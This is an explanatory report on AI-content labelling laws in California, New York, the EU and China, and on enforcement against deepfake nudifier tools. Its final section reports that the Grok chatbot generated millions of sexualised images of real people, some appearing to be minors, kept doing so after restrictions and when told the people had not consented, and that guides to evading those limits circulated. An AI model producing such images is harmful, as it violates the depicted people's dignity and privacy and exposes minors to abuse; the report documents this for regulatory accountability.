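California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in 2025 and 2026. Legislators moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the office of the law's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, gives the date as 1 August, but the statute specifies 2 August.

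The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), in the version that took effect that day, covered providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users. They had to embed a hidden disclosure in every AI-generated picture and offer users the option of adding a visible one. Because the visible label was optional, a person who wanted to deceive could leave it off.

That version lasted eight weeks, until 30 September 2026, when an amending law, SB 1000, took effect immediately. SB 1000 removes both the user threshold and the duty to offer a visible label, according to the text in the bill tracker of the news organisation CalMatters (2026). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the exemption for entertainment products, which used to include film and television, now covers only video games that users do not generate.

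As a result, a small face-swap site that Californians can use has the same duties as a global chatbot. As far as technically feasible, its provider must embed a disclosure that gives:

- the provider's name, and the name and version of the AI system;
- the time and date of the edit;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created the picture or altered it.

The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and must follow widely recognised industry standards. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure, or direct users to a suitable third-party tool. Minor modifications, such as cropping or changing the colours, do not require a disclosure, but a face swap is not a minor modification.

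#### Why the visible label went

Becker gave his reasons in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1000* (2026). He argued that visible labels suggest that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not either is true. According to the bill's findings, people also lose trust in the content's stated origin and in the authenticity of whoever appears in it when visible and hidden information conflict.

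The first argument has some force, but it would also count against a California rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large platforms will then have to show users the information in the hidden marks, and an unmarked picture will look authentic for the same reason. A better argument for the change is that little was lost, since the old law let every user leave the label off.

Platforms' duties come from the 2025 amendment, AB 853. AB 2713, which the governor signed with SB 1000, revised them before they took effect. The revised text, also in the CalMatters (2026) tracker, requires large platforms to detect provenance data, meaning information about a picture's origin and later changes. When the data show that a picture was generated or substantially altered by AI, platforms must clearly say so and name the system used. They may not knowingly remove the data. These duties apply to social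 networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They cover only provenance data that fit widely adopted specifications. The law has no equivalent to China's third class, so a platform need not look for traces of AI in a picture whose provenance data are gone.

From 1 January 2027, the Act also bars sites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly making available a system that leaves out the hidden disclosure. This could affect sites that host models adapted to real people's faces, though their operators might argue that such an adaptation is only part of a system. From 2028, camera makers' new devices must mark authentic photos by default.

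The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can sue. The Act gives individuals no right to sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so the colleague cannot claim anything under it if a provider leaves out the mark.

California dropped the visible label, but its rules on hidden marks are close to the EU's. In Becker's press release, the three chairs of the group that drafted the marking rules in the EU's Code said the Californian Act was instrumental in defining and negotiating those rules.

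### New York: labels for people who do not exist

New York requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". The governor signed the law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

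According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), a synthetic performer is a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any identifiable person. This law therefore requires a disclosure when an advertiser generates a smiling customer who never existed, but not when it uses the colleague's face.

New York already requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's picture in advertising, and the new law deals with figures for whom nobody can give consent. The older law protects the colleague but does little to inform customers. If the colleague agrees to a fake scene in which they use the product, the advertisement complies with both laws even if it doesn't mention AI. Customers would then have to rely on the general rules against deceptive advertising.

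According to Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated "Synthetic Performers"*, New York's law does not prescribe the wording of the disclosure, and it exempts audio-only advertisements and the use of AI only to translate a human performer's speech. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work itself.

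California passed a similar law, SB 1050, in September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that it also covers audio-only advertisements and likewise excludes anyone recognisable as a real person. New Californian statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January.

### Political deepfakes and compelled speech

American courts accept compulsory labels in advertising more readily than in political speech. In Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers include factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. New York's rule on synthetic performers probably passes that test. A law that forces someone to add words to a political message normally has to meet a much stricter test.

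In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign video in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire", and Elon Musk shared it. California's legislature responded with several laws that year. AB 2839 banned the distribution of certain deceptive election material. It allowed parody only with a label saying that the content had been manipulated, in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content in the months before a vote.

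Kohls sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839. He found that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video and obscure the joke. He left in force only the requirement for a spoken notice in audio recordings. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, but because it conflicted with Section 230, so that ruling leaves open whether the Constitution allows a state to make platforms label political deepfakes.

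The decisions come from a single trial court and do not bind judges elsewhere. They rested partly on the clumsy drafting of AB 2839, and the court might have accepted a smaller label. A state that copied China's rule by requiring text on every edited face would still have to justify applying it to satire and other protected speech. A hidden mark is easier to defend because it doesn't change what viewers see and the duty falls on the company that sells the tool.

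### One swapped face in three places

Suppose a company uses a face-swap app to put the colleague's face on a model in an advertisement, then posts the picture on a large social network.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must label | Provider; company declares the picture when posting; platform adds a notice | Provider marks the file; company labels the picture | Provider marks the file; platform shows the mark from 1 January 2027 |
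| What a viewer sees | Text at an edge or corner, at least 5% of the shortest side; platform's notice | EU icon or an equivalent label at first exposure | Nothing compulsory in 2026; then the platform's notice, if the mark is intact |
| What the file contains | "AIGC" metadata entry; watermark optional | Machine-readable mark; under the Code, signed metadata and a watermark | Hidden disclosure of the provider, system, time, identifier and type of edit |
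| Which exception applies | Company may request a file without the visible label, but must then label it | None; a genuine satire would get a lighter label | None; a face swap is not a minor modification |
| Maximum penalty | None in the Measures; other laws apply | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

The differences are larger for the joke film scene. If a private user makes and posts it on a personal account, a Chinese viewer should see text in the corner, because the provider puts it there before the user receives the file. A European viewer may see no label, since the user is not a deployer. From 2027, a Californian viewer will depend on the platform to show a label.

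A provider that operates in all three places can apparently meet their labelling rules with one file that carries the Chinese metadata entry, signed industry-standard metadata, an invisible watermark and a line of text in Chinese. Most providers will presumably omit the text outside China, where no law requires it and customers may dislike it.

### Why a label does not replace consent

Suppose the picture is the nude and everyone has followed the labelling rules. A line of text in the corner identifies it as AI-generated, the metadata are complete and the platform has added its notice. In China, the picture still infringes the colleague's portrait right, because the courts ask whether people can recognise the colleague. In the EU, a nudifier's provider still violates the ban on tools for intimate images, which makes no exception for marked output. In the United States, the colleague can still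 demand removal within 48 hours.

The labelling rules leave other people's rights intact. The Commission's guidelines require deployers who use the artistic exception to safeguard the depicted person's data protection and personality rights. California strengthened its labelling and likeness laws separately. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In* lists SB 1111 as signed. The bill expressly adds realistic digital replicas to the state's right of publicity and brings some uses of them under its false impersonation laws. Creating a right of publicity claim over these replicas would make little sense if a provider's hidden mark could defeat it.

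A label can matter where the offence depends on deception, as in Italy. It can also help the colleague afterwards. The Chinese metadata contain the provider's name and the picture's number. Investigators could match that number to the provider's logs, and through them to a verified user. The Californian disclosure identifies the system and the time of the edit but not the user, and the public tool that reads it is generally not allowed to reveal personal information.

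If a colleague agrees to appear in a company's advertisement, the company has the colleague's consent, but the labelling duties remain. In the EU, the company must still label the picture if customers would take it for a real photo. In China, the AI tool's provider must still put text in the corner of the picture.

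## Whom have regulators and courts acted against?

Apart from the Grok cases, authorities have acted mainly against people and companies they could easily find: users who posted pictures, app stores, and the few nudifier operators with a traceable company. China's internet regulator has removed far more tools, posts and accounts than any other authority, but it doesn't name the tools in its published totals. American prosecutors had charged three people under the TAKE IT DOWN Act by July 2026, and one of them is now in prison. In Europe, Italy acted against one nudifier in 2025, and enforcement of the EU's ban had barely begun in early December 2026.

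### China's campaigns

The Cyberspace Administration of China works largely through campaigns, in which it and its local offices focus on one kind of violation for a few months. In April 2025 it launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first stage focused on tools, including apps that digitally undressed people or cloned their faces and voices without consent. It also covered missing labels, and tutorials and advertisements for such tools. On 20 June 2025 the regulator reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts.

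These totals are hard to interpret. "Products" includes apps, AI agents and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat), so one developer can account for several. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a correction order to removal. An item may be a video or a one-line post, and 50 copies of one video may count as 50 items. The totals also include no separate figure for face-swap tools or nudifiers.

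In February 2026 the regulator reported action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a later campaign against false AI-made content that carried no label. It was thus enforcing the rules mainly against people who posted content. This is easier than checking whether each provider writes the right metadata into its files, because officials can see a missing label on the screen.

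In April 2026 the regulator started another nationwide campaign, this time against unlawful AI applications. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) lists its targets as unregistered services, weak content review, problems with training data, missing labels and false or harmful AI-generated information. In June the regulator added a public platform for reporting violations. The platform could help a depicted person who finds an unlawful tool between campaigns, but the regulator still decides whether to act.

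Chinese authorities also enforce data protection rules. In March 2025 four of them, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, announced a joint series of actions on personal data. According to Conventus Law's *China Data Protection And Cybersecurity*, officials issued violation notices that year for nearly 4,000 apps, mini-programs and software development kits (ready-made components that developers build into their apps). Officials usually meet with the company or issue a public notice, set a deadline for corrections, and remove the product if the company misses it. They removed only some of the products that received notices that year.

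The main violations were excessive data collection, unnecessary permission requests and forced personalised content. A face-swap app could be among the 4,000 for a reason unrelated to editing faces, such as demanding access to a phone's contacts. Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to prompt users to obtain consent, but neither this total nor those of the AI campaigns shows whether officials have punished any provider for failing to do so. The clearest rulings on face-swap companies are still civil judgments, such as the one that awarded Peng 3,000 yuan.

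### Chinese criminal cases

Chinese prosecutors treat sexual face editing mainly as an obscenity offence. Article 363 of the Criminal Law punishes people who make, sell or distribute obscene material for profit, and Article 364 punishes those who distribute it for other reasons.

In a typical case that Chinese state media reported in 2024, prosecutors charged a technology worker surnamed Bai under the obscenity law. He had used AI software to undress women in ordinary photos that customers sent him. He made nearly 7,000 pictures and sold them for 1.5 yuan each, earning almost 10,000 yuan.

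Obscenity prosecutions are easier to bring against people who sell images than against colleagues who make them out of spite. Under a 2004 interpretation by China's highest court and its top prosecutors, a person who makes or distributes obscene material for profit normally becomes criminally liable at 200 pictures or 20 videos. High view counts or income can also be enough. For someone who isn't seeking profit, the threshold rises to 400 pictures or 40 videos.

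A user who makes one nude of a colleague and sends it to three friends falls far below these obscenity thresholds, but the police can still impose a short administrative detention. The colleague can also seek a criminal conviction for insult or defamation, but normally has to bring the case personally, because public prosecutors take over only if the offence seriously harms public order. The obscenity thresholds are based on the number of files rather than the number of people depicted, so 200 fake nudes of one woman count the same as one each of 200 women.

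### Clothoff and the older European rules

Before the AI Act's ban on tools that make intimate images, European regulators had to use laws written for other purposes. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR against Clothoff, one of the best-known nudifiers. Clothoff's nominal operator was AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company.

On 3 October 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced an order that immediately barred the company behind Clothoff from processing the personal data of users in Italy. It objected that Clothoff let anyone, including children, create nude pictures and videos of other people. The service had no way of checking that the person depicted had agreed, and it did not tell viewers that the pictures were artificial. The order was provisional while the Garante investigated, and the Garante said it would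 examine other nudifying services too.

The Garante could act alone because Clothoff's operator had no office in the EU. When a company has its main European office in Dublin, for example, the Irish authority normally leads the case and the others have to wait. However, the Garante has little power to collect money from an operator in the British Virgin Islands.

In January 2026 the Garante followed up with a general warning that named Clothoff, Grok and ChatGPT. The regulator said that users who make or share such pictures without consent may be breaking data protection law and committing crimes. It does not appear to have fined Clothoff's operator.

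An American teenager sued the company behind Clothoff in a federal court in New Jersey in October 2025, after a classmate allegedly used the service to make a nude from a photo taken when she was 14. Her lawyers, from a legal clinic at Yale, believe that a brother and sister in Belarus run Clothoff. In January 2026 the lawyers were still struggling to deliver the court papers.

In November 2025 Britain's Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its nudifier site, Undress.cc, did not check that visitors were adults. Adequate age checks would have avoided this fine even if users had made nude images of women without their consent. Ofcom added £5,000 because the company had not answered a request for information. The site had blocked British visitors by the time of the fines.

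### The first days of the EU's ban

The European Commission's first move under the new ban on nudifiers was directed at companies that help people find them. On 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply, the Commission requested information from Meta, from Apple about its App Store, and from Google about Google Play and its search engine. It asked whether the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they were stopping users, including children, from downloading illegal apps.

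The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. It directly supervises very large platforms under that law, which requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A request for information is not an accusation of breaking the law, but the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers suggest a violation, the Commission can open formal proceedings, which can end in a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover.

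The Commission says app stores are often the main way users reach nudifiers. That may be true of apps, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's traffic figures suggest that the request about Google Search is more relevant to nudifier websites.

National authorities, which member states were supposed to designate by August 2025, are largely responsible for enforcing the ban against the tools themselves. Denmark designated its Agency for Digital Government and Italy its national cybersecurity agency. Austria had still not named an authority when the ban took effect, according to Grüne's *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026), a press release from Green members of the European Parliament. The Greens are an opposition party in Austria and criticise two members of the government by name in the release, but their claim that no authority existed is easy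 to check.

Austrians can still go to court, and they can use the AI Office's form to complain about the systems it supervises. But the office does not supervise ordinary nudifier sites, and Austria had no national supervisor that could fine them.

The Grüne release also cites a test by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and Indicator, a publication on digital deception. The ten nudifier sites most visited from the EU received about 6.3 million visits from there in October 2026, and nine were still online on 2 December. The researchers uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. No site rejected it, and five produced a nude image for free. A site that accepts such a picture without any check would presumably also accept one of a real person.

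No penalty is publicly known under the labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and providers of older systems had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period did not cover companies that publish deepfakes, which had to label them from August.

### The FTC's letters

In the United States, the FTC enforces the duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and has so far relied on letters. In the week before the duty took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X. On 20 May, the FTC (2026) sent warnings to 12 companies offering nudifiers.

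The FTC alleged that these 12 companies appeared to have no process for people to request the removal of intimate images from their sites. It did not allege that undressing people was itself a violation, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not prohibit it. A nudifier could therefore keep selling nudes if it added a request form and answered every valid request within 48 hours. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) describes the letters as warnings to stop offering the tools, but in its letter template the FTC only tells the companies to comply with the Act.

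The letters also depend on the nudifiers being covered platforms, which is plausible for a site with a public gallery of customers' pictures but doubtful for one that publishes nothing. The template mentions the FTC's general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Using that power would avoid the problem and might support a case against creating the nude images itself.

According to the template, the letter is not a formal finding of a violation. The FTC did not name the 12 companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they have complied. The agency had apparently not sued or fined anyone under the Act by early December. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published on 23 September, still invited people to report platforms that had ignored their requests.

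### Prosecutions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Act's criminal provisions have produced more visible results. On 7 April 2026 James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing "digital forgeries", the Act's term for realistic fakes. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio describes this as probably the first conviction under the Act in its announcement, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

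Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images. He sent a fake sexual video of one of them to her co-workers. He also demanded nude photos from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate images of their daughters if they refused. He posted sexual fakes of boys from his community. His phone held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models. Prosecutors charged Strahler but not the companies behind those tools.

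A judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison on 8 September 2026, 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. Little of that term can come from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because publishing a fake of an adult carries at most two years and the Act became law only weeks before his arrest, after most of the harassment had happened. Cyberstalking and the offences involving children carry much longer sentences.

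Local police had earlier failed to stop Strahler. Beck recounts in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that one of the women reported the messages to police in Hilliard, Ohio, and that Strahler admitted sending them when officers questioned him. Until then, she had thought he was a sympathetic friend and had discussed the messages with him. He faced a minor local charge and an order not to contact her. Three months later, one of her colleagues began receiving the images.

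On 20 May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced the arrests of the other two known defendants, Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas. According to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), Shannon had published at least 360 albums of fakes showing about 90 women since the Act became law, and Hernandez had published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of whom were not public figures. Both men are presumed innocent, and each faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

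Beck reports that the FBI identified Shannon by matching his profile picture on the adult site to his driving licence records. One of Hernandez's albums allegedly used graduation photos from a school yearbook. Beck concludes that the Act has helped prosecutors against the most prolific and persistent offenders, but doubts that it will do much about isolated cases. That doubt is reasonable, because posting one fake nude of a colleague can be the same crime as posting 113 albums but is much less likely to get the FBI's attention.

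Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations, a federal law enforcement agency, seized the addresses CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The sites had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. The women in them included politicians, journalists, athletes and several first ladies.

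Italian police had told the American authorities about the site. The Americans gathered evidence and passed it to France under an international convention on cybercrime, and French police arrested a man in Nice on 10 June. To seize the site's address, the Americans needed only a judge's finding of probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. Because an American company runs the central registry of .com addresses, a judge in New Jersey can take one away from an owner anywhere. The owner can try to reopen the site under an ending that another country controls, which is one reason the arrest may matter more than the seizure.

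### San Francisco and Meta go after the operators

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has pursued the nudifiers themselves for longer than any other American official. On 15 August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 of the most-visited sites. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) reported that officials were calling the suit the first of its kind. California lets certain city attorneys sue businesses over unlawful practices, and Chiu argued that the sites broke state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, real intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

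Identifying the defendants was the hardest part. Tech Policy Press' *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Et Al* (2024) lists several companies, two of them with the Estonian company suffix OÜ, and up to 50 unknown defendants. Chiu's office traced some operators by contacting companies that provided search or payment services to the sites, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

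The first judgment came in June 2025. Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites, accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites and agreed to pay $100,000 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). Ten sites had closed by then.

By February 2026 the suit had grown. In an interview with Indicator, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu said his office had delivered court papers to eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which a court can give when a defendant does not respond, against at least three more, including Itai Tech, the company that Ofcom had fined. It was still trying to reach one other defendant. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California", but a site that blocks Californian visitors can still serve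 everyone else. A default judgment is difficult to collect from a company with no American assets.

On 16 July 2026, Chiu sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its app store and Google remove five. According to TechSpot, the developers advertised most of them as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that the apps could put a person's face on explicit images or generate fake nudes. This may explain how they had stayed in the stores, since a search for nudifiers may miss an app advertised as a face swapper.

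In the letters, the city attorney accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal pornography by hosting the apps, processing payments and keeping a share. 9to5Mac's headline, *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, overstates what happened, because a city attorney's letter is a demand, not a court order. The letters could still strengthen a later case under AB 621, California's law on businesses that knowingly serve deepfake pornography sites. If a court applied that law to apps, neither company could easily claim not to have known about them after 16 July.

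In June 2025 Meta announced that it had sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong over advertisements for the company's CrushAI nudifier apps. The journalist Alexios Mantzarlis had counted more than 8,000 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's services in the first two weeks of 2025, and estimated that the apps' websites received about 90% of their traffic from Facebook and Instagram.

Meta's rules prohibit such advertisements, but Meta said that Joy Timeline kept evading its review process. Meta asked the court to stop the company from advertising on its services. Even a complete victory would leave the apps online, although losing most of their visitors would hurt them badly. The suit seeks to enforce Meta's own rules, and the women whom CrushAI's customers digitally undressed are not parties to it.

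### What the totals count, and who was out of reach

| Date | Target | Legal basis | Result | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | AI products, posts and accounts in China | Chinese internet and AI rules | Over 3,500 products, 960,000 items and 3,700 accounts | Mostly, through platforms and app stores |
| October 2025 | Clothoff | GDPR | Provisional ban on processing Italian users' data | No; British Virgin Islands company |
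| November 2025 | Itai Tech | British age-check rules | £55,000 in fines | Named company, but it ignored a request |
| December 2026 | Google Play, App Store, Google Search, Meta | Digital Services Act | Requests for information | Yes |
| May 2026 | 12 nudifier companies | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Warning letters | Unknown; FTC did not name them |
| May 2026 | Shannon and Hernandez | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Arrests and charges | Yes |
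| June 2026 | CFAKE.com, SOCFAKE.com | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Seizure; arrest in France | Yes, with French help |
| September 2026 | Strahler | TAKE IT DOWN Act and older crimes | 15 years in prison | Yes |
| Since August 2024 | Operators of nudifier sites | California law on unlawful business practices | Two settlements; 11 sites closed at least in California | Some |
| July 2026 | Apple and Google | Aiding and abetting | Letters demanding the removal of 13 apps | Yes |
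| June 2025 | Joy Timeline, maker of CrushAI | Meta's advertising rules | Suit in Hong Kong | Yes; Hong Kong company |

Chinese officials count the items they remove, while American authorities announce defendants, seizures and settlements. The seizure of CFAKE.com is one action in the American record, but deleting the same pictures individually would have added hundreds of thousands of items to a Chinese regulator's total. Much of the content that Chinese officials count also has nothing to do with anyone's face. The Chinese numbers therefore do not prove that China enforces its rules on face editing hundreds of times as strictly as the United States.

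No authority appears to publish the total number of people depicted. In the American cases, there are estimates for individual defendants: at least six women for Strahler, about 90 for Shannon and about 50 for Hernandez. The sum of these estimates would be a poor measure of how common the abuse is, because it depends on which offenders investigators caught. Some women may appear in more than one collection, and others may not know that the pictures exist.

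Location, rather than size, explains who escaped. Shannon was one man with an account on an adult site, but he was in New Jersey, where the FBI could arrest him. Clothoff had customers in many countries, and its operators could ignore a New Jersey court. China avoids part of this problem by requiring providers to register their services and verify their users, and by blocking many foreign sites, but these measures do not catch a user who runs an open model at home.

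When authorities cannot reach an operator, they can put pressure on the companies it depends on, many of which are large and easy to find. In the test that the Grüne release cites, all ten sites used the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, eight let visitors log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The AI Act's ban does not bind these companies merely for serving a nudifier, because they neither provide nor use the AI system. California's AB 621 may bind them once somebody sends them the evidence.

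## What did regulators do when Grok was used to undress people?

Many nudifier operators are hard to trace, but the companies behind Grok had known owners, offices and revenue. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, developed the chatbot. Its sister company X Corp. ran the social network where most of the edited pictures appeared. Users began undressing people with Grok at the end of 2025, and several authorities around the world acted within a fortnight. Eleven months later, Canada's privacy commissioner had found a breach of the law, but the main EU and British investigations were still open.

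### An edit button on other people's photos

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) traces the history of Grok's image function, drawing on the companies' own submissions. Grok could generate images from August 2024. In the spring of 2025 xAI let users ask the @Grok account on X to edit pictures, and in July it switched to Grok Imagine, a model that preserved the original face more accurately. On 23 and 24 December 2025 it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to Grok's own website, where they could edit the picture and download it or post it on X.

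Users could reach Grok in three ways. The @Grok account answered in public threads, while a chatbot built into X and a stand-alone app and website returned pictures privately. Both companies told the Canadian commissioner that none of the three had a process for obtaining the depicted person's consent.

Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

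### How many of the pictures were sexual?

Conger and colleagues estimated in The New York Times that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find pictures of women and the other to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the centre estimated a total of more than 23,000.

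With a random sample of that size, the estimate of 3 million has a margin of error of only about 30,000 either way at the 95% confidence level. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 pictures, and its range from sampling alone is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors by the software that classified the pictures could affect both estimates more than sampling does.

The definitions also differ. The centre counted men as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would qualify. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the centre did not examine the original photos or prompts, or assess consent. Its total is therefore not a count of non-consensual nudes. Musk had sued the centre in 2023 over its earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case. Readers who distrust the centre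 because of that dispute can use the newspaper's more cautious count, which also exceeds a million.

Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, looked at more than 20,000 images from the week beginning 25 December. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

X gave the Canadian commissioner a much smaller figure, which counts only posts removed after reports from users in Canada. X said it had removed 126 such posts containing intimate or child abuse images by 6 March. xAI had no reliable way to produce such a figure for its app and website.

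### What xAI restricted, and what still worked

X and xAI say they learned of the problem on 28 December and began searching for offending pictures that day. In early January X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

On 8 January X limited @Grok's image functions to paying subscribers. Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children* quotes X's argument that this would help it hold abusers accountable. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on the same day it blocked @Grok from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes. The number of images fell sharply. On 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal clothing.

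On 14 January X extended the limits to all users, including paying ones, and announced that @Grok would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked the function in countries where such pictures are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had applied the same blocks to the stand-alone app and website on 14 January, but eight days later Conger and colleagues reported that both still let users generate sexual content in private. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

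In March X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner was unimpressed, because X did not say how many violations there had been before and xAI supplied no figures for its app. After the commissioner shared preliminary findings, xAI said it had become better at detecting requests to remove clothing. It had also stopped free users from generating anything in the app's image section.

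In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. The images show that xAI was still hosting such material, but some may have been made before the restrictions.

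### Britain and the problem of the private chatbot

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

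Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to services that let users interact, provide search or produce pornographic material, and that many chatbots do none of these. On 3 February Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate stand-alone Grok for generating illegal images. It can examine how X handled a picture of an undressed person in a public thread, but not how xAI's app produced the same picture for one user.

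Ofcom researchers planned to test X and Grok using their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified users see pornography. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding, and its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), lists the case as open, with another update promised by the end of the year.

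The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, had opened its own investigation by 3 February, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The investigation could also cover unpublished pictures, which would fill much of the gap in Ofcom's powers.

### The EU's two cases and a French criminal investigation

On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the main issues are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so.

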